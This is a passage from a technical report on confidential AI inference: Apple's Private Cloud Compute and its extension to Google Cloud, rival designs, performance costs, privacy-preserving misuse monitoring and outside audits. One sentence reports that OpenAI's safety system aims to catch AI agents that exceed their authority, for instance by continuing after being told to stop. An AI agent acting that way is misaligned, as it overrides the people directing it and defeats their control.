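2. The device checks each node's certificate and attestation, and looks up the node's measurement in a transparency log, a public record to which Apple can add entries but from which it cannot remove them unnoticed.
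3. The device encrypts the request, then encrypts the key to it separately for each node that passed. The load balancer handles only ciphertext.
4. One node decrypts the request, returns an answer and deletes the data.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) writes the check in the second step as

accept B if the attestation of m(B) is valid and m(B) ∈ L

where B is the server's software, m(B) its measurement and L the log. The log shows that the measurement belongs to a release that Apple has publicly committed to.

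A launch measurement is of little use if someone can add programs afterwards. Apple therefore signs a list of permitted programs for each PCC node, and the node's Secure Enclave loads it. Nobody can extend the list while the node is running, and the node cannot generate new executable code.

Apple left out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging. Staff see only metrics and log entries whose format Apple has fixed and reviewed in advance. The Secure Enclave generates new disk encryption keys at every restart and never saves them, so anything a program wrote to the disk by mistake becomes unreadable.

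This is less useful to a customer who distrusts Apple itself. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security consultancy, pointed out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, objects that the company running the service also vouches for its hardware. If Apple's certification process failed, there would be no second company's signature to reveal it.

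### Hiding the target

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but Apple's 2024 model includes an attacker who can open a node and defeat some of its hardware protection. Apple tries to make such attacks expensive. It photographs each server's components at high resolution during manufacture, seals the case and arms a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again in the data centre, with an outside observer present, before Apple certifies its keys.

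Apple also assumes that an attacker may still compromise a few nodes, and tries to prevent the attacker from using them to target a specific person. The attacker would need to recognise that person's requests before decryption and route them to a compromised node, and PCC withholds the information needed to do this.

A network address is one way to identify a user, so each request passes through a relay that another company runs. The relay can see the address but not the contents of the request, which it forwards to PCC without the address. An attacker would have to compromise both the relay and PCC to steer requests by address.

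The user's account would be another, because PCC has to check that the sender is entitled to use it. For this check, Apple uses blind signatures, which let a service sign a token without seeing it. In a toy version, every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 33. The service's public exponent is 3 and its private exponent is 7.

1. The device wants a signature on the token 4. It picks a secret number, 2, and sends 4 × 2³ = 32.
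2. The service raises 32 to the 7th power, which leaves a remainder of 32, and returns that.
3. The device divides by its secret number and gets 16, a valid signature on 4.
4. When the device later spends the token, PCC checks that 16³ leaves a remainder of 4.

The service signed 32 and later receives 4 and 16. A different token and secret number could also have produced 32, so the service cannot connect what it signed with what it later receives. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long. A device first obtains a long-lived token from a service that can identify the user, exchanges it through the relay for a batch of single-use tokens, and uses one of these for each request.

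The short list of nodes limits the damage further. If PCC had 10,000 nodes and a device encrypted each request for 20 of them, a compromised node could decrypt about one request in 500. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could put that node on every list, but it would then appear 500 times as often as expected. Apple says the load balancer's choices can be audited statistically for this reason.

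None of this hides a name that the user types into the prompt, and a heavy user will eventually reach a compromised node by chance.

The running service did not entirely match this description when Dittmar and colleagues examined it on Apple devices. They found that each single-use token contains a number calculated from the long-lived token and a random value called a salt. Anyone with both tokens and the salt can tell which requests came from the same device. Only the node that processes a request receives all three, so a compromised node could group the requests it handles by device. It could not use the tokens to get more requests sent to it or to learn the device owner's name.

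Dittmar and colleagues also managed to use a token meant for single use between two and five times, and to send requests with tokens from another Mac. The node accepted a long-lived token whose signature they had replaced with zeros, although Apple's published source code contains a check for this. These faults weaken Apple's protection against abuse more than they weaken users' privacy. The greater concern is transparency. The researchers note that outsiders cannot rebuild PCC's software from source, so outsiders cannot tell from the published code what the service actually does.

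### The move to Google Cloud

Apple built its newest models with Google, using the technology behind Gemini. The most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using other software, run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. Apple also continues to run PCC on Apple silicon, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026).

Apple's June 2026 announcement, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, keeps all five requirements and describes new ways to meet them. Intel's TDX isolates the virtual machines, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs run in confidential mode, and the Titan security chip on Google's servers helps protect the start-up process. Google owns these servers and employs the people who can physically access them, so Apple now has to keep out Google's insiders as well as its own.

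Apple says it does "not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" to defend against attackers with privileged access outside the confidential virtual machine, including through side channels. It therefore includes the firmware, the host and guest operating systems, and the applications in the trusted computing base. All of them must meet the same rules on publication and privileged access.

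Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, explained the thinking at the Confidential Computing Summit later that month. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that he ranked AI services on four levels:

| Level | What protects the user |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mostly the provider's policies |
| 1 | A closed inference environment that auditors can check, with measured start-up |
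| 2 | Public transparency, anonymous sign-in and non-targetability as well |
| 3 | Defences against advanced side channels and tampering with hardware before installation as well |

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) also reports Krstić's view that most production systems reach level 1 at best. The scale closely follows Apple's design, so it is better evidence of Apple's priorities than of how its competitors rank. But it treats side channels as a separate problem from basic isolation.

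### Why a larger trusted base can be safer

Engineers normally try to keep the trusted computing base (TCB) small, which is why confidential computing removed the host from it. Apple's design puts the host back, which looks like a step backwards.

Apple includes the host in the trusted computing base because it promises more than an ordinary CVM guarantees. An ordinary CVM guarantees that the host cannot read the guest's memory directly, which can hold even when the host is hostile. Apple promises that nobody with privileged access will learn a user's prompt by any route. TDXRay showed that a TDX server cannot guarantee this if the host can run arbitrary software, so Apple can keep its promise only if the host does not attack the guest.

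Users of an ordinary CVM also depend on the host behaving well, but calling the host "untrusted" does not limit what software it runs. Attesting the host does limit this, provided that outsiders can inspect the approved software and that the software gives administrators no access.

A little logic makes the comparison clearer. Let G mean that the guest's software is sound. Let T mean that the processor and GPU protect the guest against anything the host's software might do. Let H mean that the host runs only its approved software, that this software does not spy on the guest, and that nobody has taken it over. Leaving physical attacks aside, a prompt is safe

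- in an ordinary CVM if G and T;
- in a CVM on an attested host if G and (T or H).

The second condition is easier to meet. TDX stays on, so if someone takes over the host, the guest still has the protection of an ordinary CVM. If TDX leaks information, a host that runs as intended does not collect it. The larger TCB would weaken security only if attesting the host opened a new way into the guest.

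Consider a Google administrator who wants to use TDXRay against PCC:

1. The attack requires code in the host's kernel that normal server software does not contain, so the administrator has to add it.
2. If the administrator installs a modified kernel and restarts the server, the host's measurement should change.
3. The user's device should not find the new measurement among the approved ones, and should refuse to encrypt a request for that server.
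4. If the administrator tries to add the code to a running kernel, the kernel should reject it, because PCC's rules forbid loading extra software at runtime.
5. That leaves the option of exploiting a flaw in the approved host while it is running. The measurement would stay the same, and the device would keep sending requests.

This argument is based on the design and has not been tested. Hornetz and colleagues attacked ordinary TDX servers, and Apple does not explain in its announcement how evidence about the host reaches the user's device. The argument also applies to Heckler's false interrupts, which need a modified hypervisor.

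Ordinary Linux servers come with tracing and performance tools, some of which an administrator could use to observe a guest without changing the kernel. If the approved host software included those tools, the host would still pass attestation. Apple's ban on privileged access is therefore as important as the measurement, and outsiders need to check the host's software for such tools.

A tokenizer with data-oblivious lookups would add a separate protection by hiding the prompt even from a compromised host. Apple's announcement does not mention one.

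### The other layers

Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet to guard against supply-chain tampering. Like other lists of approved machines, the ledger could also exclude a server that an attacker had tapped at home. An insider could try to register a rogue server for one night, but could not delete the entry afterwards without leaving evidence. The ledger is less useful against tampering with a server that is already listed.

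The second layer protects against stolen keys. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors. Someone with a key stolen from an Intel processor could forge a TDX report but would still lack the other vendor's signature. InfoQ concludes that compromising a single vendor would not break the verification chain. That is a fair conclusion about forged signatures, but a flaw in TDX or in the GPU could expose prompts even if every signature were genuine.

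The protection is also weaker if one person can attack both roots. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of defeating each root in a given year. If the two were independent, the chance of defeating both would be 0.04%. But a technician with access to the server can reach the Intel processor and the Titan chip in the same visit, so their chance could be much higher. A second root would catch a false measurement like DDRop's only if it measured the same guest, and Apple does not say which pairs of roots cover which software.

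To limit the harm from malicious requests, Apple has a separate process inside the guest first parse each request's network data. The process runs in its own namespace, which limits the files, programs and connections it can access. On PCC, an attacker who exploited a bug in this process should find only their own request, and would need a second flaw to reach the inference software. At NEAR AI, a single request from the internet led to the attacker's code running beside other users' prompts.

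The inference software that users share runs only briefly before PCC replaces it with a fresh copy, so an intruder in the old copy loses access. If a copy handled 20 requests a minute and lasted ten minutes, one break-in would expose at most 200 requests. Apple did not give the actual lifetime in its announcement, and an intruder could break in again for as long as the flaw remained.

A dedicated CVM holds the attested keys and receives no input from outside. On Apple silicon, the Secure Enclave protects the keys similarly. An intruder in the inference software might still read requests as they arrive, but should not be able to extract a key. With a stolen key, the intruder could decrypt recorded requests or impersonate the server in a relay attack. The separation helps less against a memory tap, because the key-holding CVM also keeps its data in a server's memory modules.

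The last layer opens the host to inspection. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), who both work for Google, say in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google jointly built an open-source host stack to support PCC's transparency. With the source code, a researcher can look for an administrator's shell, a tracing tool or careless logging. To connect that code to the running host, the researcher also needs to build it and get the same measurement, or analyse the published binary directly.

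### Where the design can still fail

Approved software can contain bugs. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security company Sentry, describes one in PCC's own code, CVE-2026-20685. Adding the host's software to the TCB gives researchers more to inspect, and a flaw in that software could restore the side channels that Apple hopes to exclude.

Physical attacks became a greater concern when DDRop appeared, three months after Apple's announcement. The announcement offers the ledger for Google's servers but does not mention the tamper switches and component photographs that protect Apple's own servers.

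An attested host may make such an attack harder, because TEE.fail and DDRop both rely on software as well as an interposer. A technician who installed the interposer on a PCC server would have no administrator's account from which to run that software. But the interposer might be able to corrupt the host's own memory after the server had measured it, which would give the technician an administrator's control. No published work has tested either possibility. Non-targetability remains the better protection, because it limits the value of any one server to an attacker.

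Apple also decides which software its devices trust. A rogue team, a stolen signing key or a secret court order could lead to the approval of a release that copied prompts. The log would preserve the release's measurement, which should deter anyone who fears discovery. However, Apple's 2024 commitment allows it up to 90 days after logging to publish the software, so a malicious release could be in use for weeks before anyone outside Apple had a copy to examine.

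The Google Cloud version partly answers the objection that Apple vouches for its own hardware, because Intel and NVIDIA now sign part of the evidence. But Google both operates the servers and makes the Titan chip, so the rule requiring two independent roots is particularly important when Titan is one of them.

With more vendors involved, users also have to trust additional firmware, attestation systems and supply chains, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* notes. Two roots of trust protect against one dishonest signature, but a flaw in any other component could still compromise the path. The GPU reads every prompt, so a serious flaw in NVIDIA's firmware could expose prompts even if Intel, Google and Apple had made no mistakes.

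InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, asking what happens if a government makes a demand that binds Google but would not bind Apple. If the design works, Google has no account or command that would let it hand over a prompt, and it cannot install its own software without losing the devices' trust. A government could still order Google to open a server. Apple and Google have not said which of Google's regions PCC uses, so users do not know which countries' courts could give that order.

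### What Apple has delivered since June

Apple said that PCC on Google Cloud would move towards the full set of protections during a preview over the summer, but did not say which protections would come last. A user's request during the preview may therefore have had less protection than the announcement describes.

| Promised in June 2026 | Public record since then |
|---|---|
| A technical talk at the Confidential Computing Summit | Krstić gave it that month |
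| The complete set of protections, phased in over the summer | InfoQ still described a preview in July; Apple had set no exact completion date |
| An update to the PCC Security Guide covering Google Cloud, later in 2026 | Apple expanded the guide in July, but its list of topics does not name Google Cloud |
| An open-source host stack | Google's June announcement described it without naming a repository |

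ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, dates the guide's expansion to 7 July in its *Change record* (2026). It recorded a smaller change on 14 August. ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide* still listed the August version as the latest at its last capture, on 21 October. The service tracks the guide's front page, so Apple may have added details about Google Cloud elsewhere. Apple's deadline is the end of December.

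According to ConductAtlas's capture of the July guide, PCC now has a "Multi-Turn Agent" that handles conversations over a lasting connection and keeps a limited amount of data between requests. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest reading of stateless computation. The 2024 design deleted a user's data once it had returned the response, so users need to know what the agent keeps and when it deletes it.

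The guide also describes "transitive trust", in which one node checks another's attestation on behalf of the user's device. An agent may need several nodes for one task, and the device cannot easily check them all in advance. The device must then rely on the first node to reject a bad one, so a flaw in that node's checks could let a prompt reach a server that the device would have refused.

Apple (2026) published an Ernst & Young report on part of the older system, the controls over how Apple prepares PCC servers for use. The report covers the year to 30 April 2026, which ended more than a month before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud.

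## How other providers draw the trust boundary

Apple attests the host because it does not want to rely on the processor alone to keep a hostile administrator out. Other providers mostly attest only the guest virtual machine. Of these, Google, Meta and Cohere have working services, OpenAI is testing one with a few customers, and Anthropic and an academic team have published designs.

### Google and Meta

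Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 for phone features that need a larger model than the phone can run. Yagnik's *Private AI Compute* (2025) names two such features on Pixel phones, Magic Cue's suggestions and transcript summaries in the Recorder app.

As in Apple's design, the phone sends its request through another company's relay and presents an anonymous token to prove it may use the service. It then opens an encrypted session with a server in an AMD-based TEE and checks that server's attestation. For this step, Google's technical brief cites the Noise encryption protocol and Oak, Google's open-source attestation software. The server passes the prompt to Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips, which run the Gemini model. Google has removed shell access from the TPU machines.

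AMD's signature covers only the first part of this route. For the TPUs, users depend on Google, which designed the chips, runs the servers, employs the technicians and writes the software. Google therefore fills four of the five adversaries' roles. Its internal rules allow only reviewed and authorised code to run on its machines, which is a real obstacle to a rogue employee, but Google enforces those rules and could change them.

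*OpenPcc* objects to Google's system, as it does to Apple's, because the company running the service also vouches for the hardware. This contradicts the paper's own comparison table, which gives Google full marks for separating the two roles. The objection holds for the TPUs but not for the AMD machines. According to *OpenPcc*, Google also publishes a ledger of its software, but not the programs or their source code. An outsider can therefore see that Google has committed to a release but cannot find out what the release does.

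Meta's Private Processing, which produces WhatsApp's message summaries, hides the user's identity in much the same way, with a third-party relay and anonymous credentials. It runs on confidential virtual machines with GPUs in confidential mode, so the chipmakers, rather than Meta, sign the attestation evidence. The phone compares the measurements in that evidence with a third party's ledger. This protects users against Meta's staff better than a policy would, provided someone outside Meta can inspect the software behind the measurements.

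Meta does not attest the host to the user's phone. An administrator who replaced the hypervisor could record page faults and cache activity, and a technician could tap the memory. The relay and the credentials limit the damage from both attacks by making it hard to pick out one person's requests. Outside firms have audited Google's and Meta's services and found weaknesses in each.

### Anthropic's design for weights and prompts

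Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reference design rather than a running service. They treat protecting prompts and protecting weights as separate goals, and a system can meet one without the other. For example, if the cloud provider decrypts prompts at its gateway before forwarding them to the TEE, the weights may be safe, but the provider can read every conversation. Customers of a confidential inference service should ask whether it protects prompts, weights, or both.

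The program inside the TEE is a generic loader. It contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it, and it can run different models without changing. The weights sit in ordinary storage in encrypted form, and the loader obtains the key to them in four steps:

1. The loader opens an encrypted connection to a key management service, which holds the key.
2. It sends an attestation that includes a public key it has just created.
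3. The key service checks the attestation against the software that the model's owner has approved.
4. If they match, the service encrypts the weights' key with the loader's public key and sends it back.

Which insiders can bypass this protection depends on where the key service runs. The cloud company's own key service is convenient, but anyone who takes over the model owner's administrator account there can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. The owner can instead run the key service on its own machines, which removes that risk but requires the owner to build and secure the service. A third option, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require, is to generate the key inside the TEE and never let it leave.

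For models that dangerous, the design may even deny the model's owner access to the unencrypted weights. The owner would either train the model inside a TEE or destroy the unencrypted weights once the encrypted copy exists. No other design discussed here tries to keep a company's staff from accessing the company's own weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also explain why publishing the loader's source code isn't enough. Whoever compiles the code could add a back door, and an attacker who breaks into the build system could do so without the company knowing. They prefer a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same code and check that they get identical programs. Failing that, experts can compare the finished program with the source.

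The design still requires trust in the hardware vendor, and it does not attest the host. It also allows accelerators with no confidential mode, which the server attaches to a TEE on the CPU. Its designers acknowledge that this arrangement isn't airtight, because data travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

### OpenAI's pilot and Cohere's product

OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside isolated hardware that can prove what it runs. He also reports that OpenAI is adding capacity for a wider release but has given no date. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report, the product is in alpha and has no published price.

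OpenAI wants to go further than the pilot. In an advertisement for engineers, it says its Private Computing team wants users' data to stay private "even from OpenAI" in ChatGPT, the API and future consumer devices. That would mean protecting data from the company's own staff as well as the host's administrator. But neither Faisal nor 凤凰网 names the processors, explains who checks the attestation or mentions the host, so it is not yet clear which of the five adversaries the pilot protects against.

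Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault product on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge. The product pairs a confidential virtual machine on TDX or SEV-SNP with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere registers the expected measurements with Intel's Trust Authority, an attestation service, which checks them when the machine starts. Each answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner could not establish whether verification happens once at start-up or on every request.

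Each customer gets a separate deployment, so different customers never share a prompt cache or batch, and the leaks between users described earlier can arise only among one company's own staff. However, everyone who administers a server knows whose data it handles. A technician who wants a particular bank's prompts knows which server to target, and a relay can't hide this because that server handles only the bank's data.

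Cohere told Kerner that no one, including Cohere and the cloud provider, can see customers' data. That fairly describes how the hardware stops an administrator from reading data directly, but it overstates the protection against an administrator who watches memory accesses or a technician with an interposer. Cohere's staff also write the serving software. Until the company publishes that software, as it plans to, customers can verify which version is running but not what it does with a prompt.

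### An open design on ordinary hardware

*OpenPcc* combines much of Apple's approach with chips anyone can buy. The prototype runs in a TDX guest with an NVIDIA H100, has no shell or administrator account, and wipes each prompt and its cached values before returning the answer. Intel's Trust Authority signs one token that covers both the CPU and the GPU and commits to the server's public key. The client checks the signature, the reported configuration and the key before it encrypts a prompt. Because the source code is public, an outsider should be able to rebuild the software and compare measurements, which neither Apple's nor Google's users can do.

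The prototype's checks are looser than the design suggests in two ways, both easy to correct. First, its client accepts a server whose status is "OutOfDate", which means the processor's firmware lacks published security fixes. Second, the researchers' list of checks names the guest's firmware but not its kernel or applications, although their security argument depends on all three. If the client checks only the firmware, a hostile host could start its own operating system and still pass.

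The design treats the cloud operator as hostile, but it does not attest the host's software and leaves side channels out of scope, so an administrator could still record memory accesses. A gateway chooses which server handles each request but cannot read prompts. An insider who controls the gateway could still send one customer's traffic to a tapped machine that passes every check. The design calls for a third-party relay to hide who sent each request. In the tests, the client, gateway and server all ran on one physical machine.

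| Design | Host attested to the user | Accelerator protection | User anonymity | Code published | Public log | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Private AI Compute (in use) | No; Google checks its own machines | Google's own, on TPUs | Relay and anonymous tokens | Not the service itself | Yes | Commissioned audit |
| Meta Private Processing (in use) | No | GPU's confidential mode | Relay and anonymous credentials | Not enough to rebuild the service | Yes, held by a third party | Commissioned audits |
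| Cohere Model Vault (in use) | Not described | NVIDIA's confidential mode | None; one customer per deployment | Planned | Not described | Customers can check attestations |
| OpenAI Private Inference (pilot) | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described | Attestation promised |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic (proposal) | No | Native, or attached to a CPU TEE | Not covered | Shared or open source | Not covered | Reproducible builds |
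| *OpenPcc* (prototype) | No | NVIDIA's confidential mode | Relay, in the design only | Yes | Yes, in the design | Anyone can rebuild it |

### What the protection costs in speed

Encrypting memory and checking attestations take time, but the measured performance loss for language models is small. *Confidential LLM Inference* compares protected and unprotected runs of Meta's Llama 2 on Intel server processors, and adds a test on the H100. *OpenPcc* measures a complete service.

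| Hardware | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One Xeon Gold 6530, SGX | Llama 2 7B, 1,024 tokens in and 128 out | 4.8–6.2% |
| The same processor, TDX | The same | 5.5–10.7% |
| Two Xeon processors, TDX | Llama 2 | 12.1–23.8% |
| H100 in confidential mode | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% of throughput |
| TDX guest with one H100 | Llama 3 8B, prompts of 32 to 1,024 tokens, 128 out | First token 6.7% later and throughput 3.8% lower (medians) |

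Part of the TDX overhead comes from virtualization rather than security. Running the model in an ordinary virtual machine added 1.8–5.4% overhead compared with running it directly on the server, and TDX added 3.0–7.0% to that. Most cloud customers rent virtual machines anyway, so the second figure is more relevant to them.

The performance loss grows when a model runs across two processors, because the link between them encrypts all traffic and the TDX software could not reliably keep data in the memory nearest the processor using it. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not fit in one processor's memory and took more than 200 milliseconds per token, slower than the researchers' estimate of reading speed. CPUs can be cheaper than confidential GPUs for small models, but they are poorly suited to large ones.

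On GPUs, the relative overhead of protection falls as the workload grows, because much of it is fixed per request or command. In the *OpenPcc* tests, protection increased the time to first token by 28.9% for a single 32-token prompt, but by only 0.8% (from 2,700 to 2,722 milliseconds) for 64 prompts of 1,024 tokens each. Asad and Grunseid's figure of 1–3% overhead for a well-configured Blackwell server fits this pattern.

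Attestation is slow, at about two seconds, but a client doesn't need a new one for every prompt. If N requests share one attestation, each bears

2,032 / N + 1.53 milliseconds.

The check adds two seconds to a single request, but the average overhead falls to about 22 milliseconds per request over a hundred requests and 3.6 milliseconds over a thousand. Reusing the check weakens security, because the client keeps trusting the server for some minutes afterward.

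The percentages in *OpenPcc* probably understate the design's overhead a little, because a fixed delay is a smaller share of a slower service's response time. The unprotected baseline used the same gateway and message format, which had already cut throughput from 63 tokens per second to 26 in the heaviest test.

Confidential inference hardware is fast enough that speed is not a reasonable objection to using it. THOR, a cryptographic system that computes on encrypted data, produces about 0.2 tokens per second, compared with 88 for a single conversation in *OpenPcc*. The larger expense comes from defences that these benchmarks leave out. Protection from side channels also requires the provider to separate users' caches, pad its network traffic and give each customer a whole GPU, which gives up savings that make a shared service cheap.

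### Finding misuse without reading prompts

AI companies watch for people who use their models to plan attacks or write malicious software. In an ordinary service, a program flags suspicious conversations and an employee reads some of them. Confidential inference removes the employee's access, so the program has to run inside the protected boundary and send out only its conclusions.

Checking a model's answers without exposing them is fairly easy when a program can judge each answer separately. Meta runs a second model in a protected machine, the Output Guard, which checks whether a WhatsApp summary complies with Meta's rules before the user gets it. If the program only blocks a bad summary, nobody outside has to learn about it.

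Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of questions that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. To catch this, the provider has to keep earlier prompts, which conflicts with stateless processing, and know which ones belong together, which conflicts with anonymity. A service that uses single-use tokens like Apple's or Google's deliberately removes the links between requests that this monitoring needs.

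Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton have since restricted their use of Anthropic's models, according to press reports that Kerner cites. In September Anthropic announced an alternative. According to 凤凰网, it stores the data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys and sends alerts straight to the customer, and no employee reads the content.

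OpenAI now offers Private Safety Processing alongside Private Inference. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system in which customers keep their own prompts and answers, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related interactions together. When they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can act on that information, and the customer can choose to share more to appeal. OpenAI also wants the system to catch AI agents that exceed their authority, for instance by continuing after someone has told them to stop.

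The automated systems must read the content unencrypted, no matter who holds the keys to the stored copy. OpenAI's August description does not mention TEEs. Unless these systems run in attested machines, the claim that staff cannot see the content being processed depends on OpenAI's internal controls, as ordinary zero data retention does.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, rejects the assumption that safety requires broad access to users' data. Encryption, confidential computing and attestation can enforce limits on who reads what, so a company can run strong safeguards without making human access routine, and outsiders can audit those limits better than they can audit a policy. The argument is strongest for companies that would otherwise refuse monitoring. For example, a hospital that cannot let a supplier store patients' records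 may accept a monitoring program that reports only a category.

Whether the alerts are safe depends on who controls the program that sends them. With ten categories and three levels of severity, a request can produce one of 30 alerts or none, which is at most about five bits of information and far too little to carry a prompt. But an insider who can change the rules could make the program raise an alert whenever a conversation mentions a certain person's illness, so that a single alert would reveal the mention. If the program can search stored conversations repeatedly, the insider can use a new rule each time, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of a million possibilities.

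The defence is to include the rules in the attestation, so customers notice any change, and to limit the number of outgoing alerts. Publishing the rules in full would also tell attackers how to avoid them. Letting independent auditors inspect the rules in confidence is probably the best compromise, though customers then have to trust the auditors.

Mistakes are also harder to sort out when employees can't read the conversations. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its detection program catches 90 of those but wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations. That produces about 10,000 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. An employee who could read the flagged conversations would quickly dismiss most of the false alerts. Without that access, the provider has to ignore alerts, punish innocent customers or ask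 customers for their data. Looking at several interactions together may reduce the number of false alerts, but OpenAI's August announcement includes no error rates.

The customer may also be the one misusing the model. OpenAI can then suspend the account based on a category and a severity, but the evidence stays with the customer, who has every reason not to share it. Anthropic's alternative is even weaker in this case if the alert goes only to the customer. Both schemes work better when the customer is an honest company with a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems of such systems.

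Privacy advocates have the opposite worry, that exceptions will grow. OpenAI already makes one. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as such for staff to review, even for customers with zero data retention. A government could demand further categories, and a provider that has built a channel for alerts can no longer say it has no way to comply. Stored conversations can also be subject to legal demands. A judge forced OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, according to an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance and written in support of an apparently separate project also called OpenPCC. If customers held the keys, such an order would be much less useful against OpenAI, but a court could send it to the customer instead.

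According to The Next Web, Private Safety Processing is available to eligible business customers, not ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Extending it to consumers would be harder because most have no servers of their own, no security team to investigate an alert and no wish to manage encryption keys. OpenAI would therefore have to find someone else to hold their conversations and the evidence.

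## How outside researchers test these systems

Few users can check a confidential inference service themselves, so they depend on outsiders who can. A company can hire a security firm to review its service, or publish its software and pay anyone who finds a flaw. Volunteers read whatever is public. Academic researchers usually choose their own targets and attack the processors that these services run on.

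| Kind of assessment | Access | Scope | Who pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned review | Source code, staff, sometimes test servers | Agreed with the company | The company | Anything from a summary to a full report |
| Open research programme | Published software on the researcher's own computer | Any flaw in that software | The company, but only for results | A short notice and the researcher's own account |
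| Volunteer audit | Public code, settings and attestation evidence | Whatever the volunteer picks | Usually nobody | Usually everything |
| Academic attack research | A laboratory server with full control of the host | One processor feature or protocol | Mostly universities and grants | A paper, often with code |

### Google's commissioned review

Google hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review Private AI Compute before its launch. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project.

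| Phase | Person-days | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1, April to May | 21 | Overall architecture |
| 2, first stage | 20 | Encryption and attestation between the phone, the front-end servers and the model servers |
| 2, second stage | 44 | The relay, the software log, outgoing connections and the front-end server's source code |
| 3 | 15 | Writing and checking the public summary |

The review excluded the phone apps that use the service and the AMD confidential computing platform, so it provides no evidence about what a hostile hypervisor could learn from Google's AMD servers. Google received the detailed reports privately. The public summary lists eleven findings (three medium risk, four low risk and four informational). It marks all eleven as "reported", so it does not confirm that Google has fixed any of them.

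The most important privacy finding is a timing leak in the system that hides users' identities. The phone first contacts an issuing server, which can identify the device and gives it a blind-signed token. The phone then sends the prompt through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly. The blind signature prevents Google from matching the token to the device, but the phone contacts the issuing server shortly before it sends the prompt. If no other phone contacts the server around that time, an insider who can see the timestamps of both the token requests and the prompts can tell who sent the prompt.

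Most people are hard to identify among many users, but people with unusual habits are easier to pick out. Suppose a million phones use the service at random times, and 200 of them contact the issuing server in the window before an unusually large request arrives. The next day the same phone sends a similar request, again with 200 phones in its window. The chance that any other phone appears in both windows is only about 4%.

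Anderson and colleagues rate the leak as hard to exploit but of medium risk overall. They call timing attacks the most prominent privacy risk in the system, because a lone insider could in principle carry one out with little chance of detection. Google replied that the risk is theoretical and that the number of simultaneous users makes requests hard to match. This is a good answer for an ordinary request at a busy time, but a weaker one for the reviewers' own examples, such as someone who regularly uploads large documents or always sends two requests together. The reviewers understood that Google was working on a mitigation.

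The reviewers also found weaknesses in how the system handles attestation. The protocol between phone and server keeps no complete record of the messages for both sides to verify, which might let an attacker interfere with the exchange. Google is designing a fix. One function in the same software reports success even if no attestation has succeeded. The reviewers did not expect this to happen in normal use, but recommended that the function fail instead. A third weakness affects how Google's server checks the certificates of Android phones, so it concerns abuse of the service more than users' privacy.

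The review also describes how the phone checks servers indirectly. The phone has a fixed public key, and a key service inside Google holds the matching private key. The service uses the private key for the front-end server only if Borg Prime, the program that manages tasks across Google's network, has approved that server's attestation. The phone therefore relies on Google to check Google's servers instead of comparing measurements itself. Anderson and colleagues conclude that users are well protected against malicious insiders "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose their data.

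They also say they know of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google left out. That seems generous, because Apple publishes the programs its servers run, while an auditor of Google's service needed internal access that only Google could grant. Publishing the programs would leave Google with the same power but make its use easier to detect. Google says it plans to let outside experts inspect attestation evidence, commission more audits and add the service to its bug bounty.

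The reviewers also had to take some things on trust. They lacked the permissions to test whether a crash would save users' prompts, so Google's staff shared a screen, crashed the three programs that they said handle raw user data, and showed that none of them saved its memory. The crash tool still displayed the programs' error messages, which could contain a prompt if the code printed one by mistake. Google replied that its systems remove variable text from such messages, but admitted that it could not rule out bugs in the removal.

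The reviewers had the same problem with outgoing connections. They looked at more than 370 internal services that the system may contact, but had little background on what each one does, and some links to the services' definitions returned nothing. A motivated outsider with 100 person-days can find flaws in a system of this size, but would need far more time and knowledge of Google's network to show that there is no route out.

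### Two reviews of Meta's service

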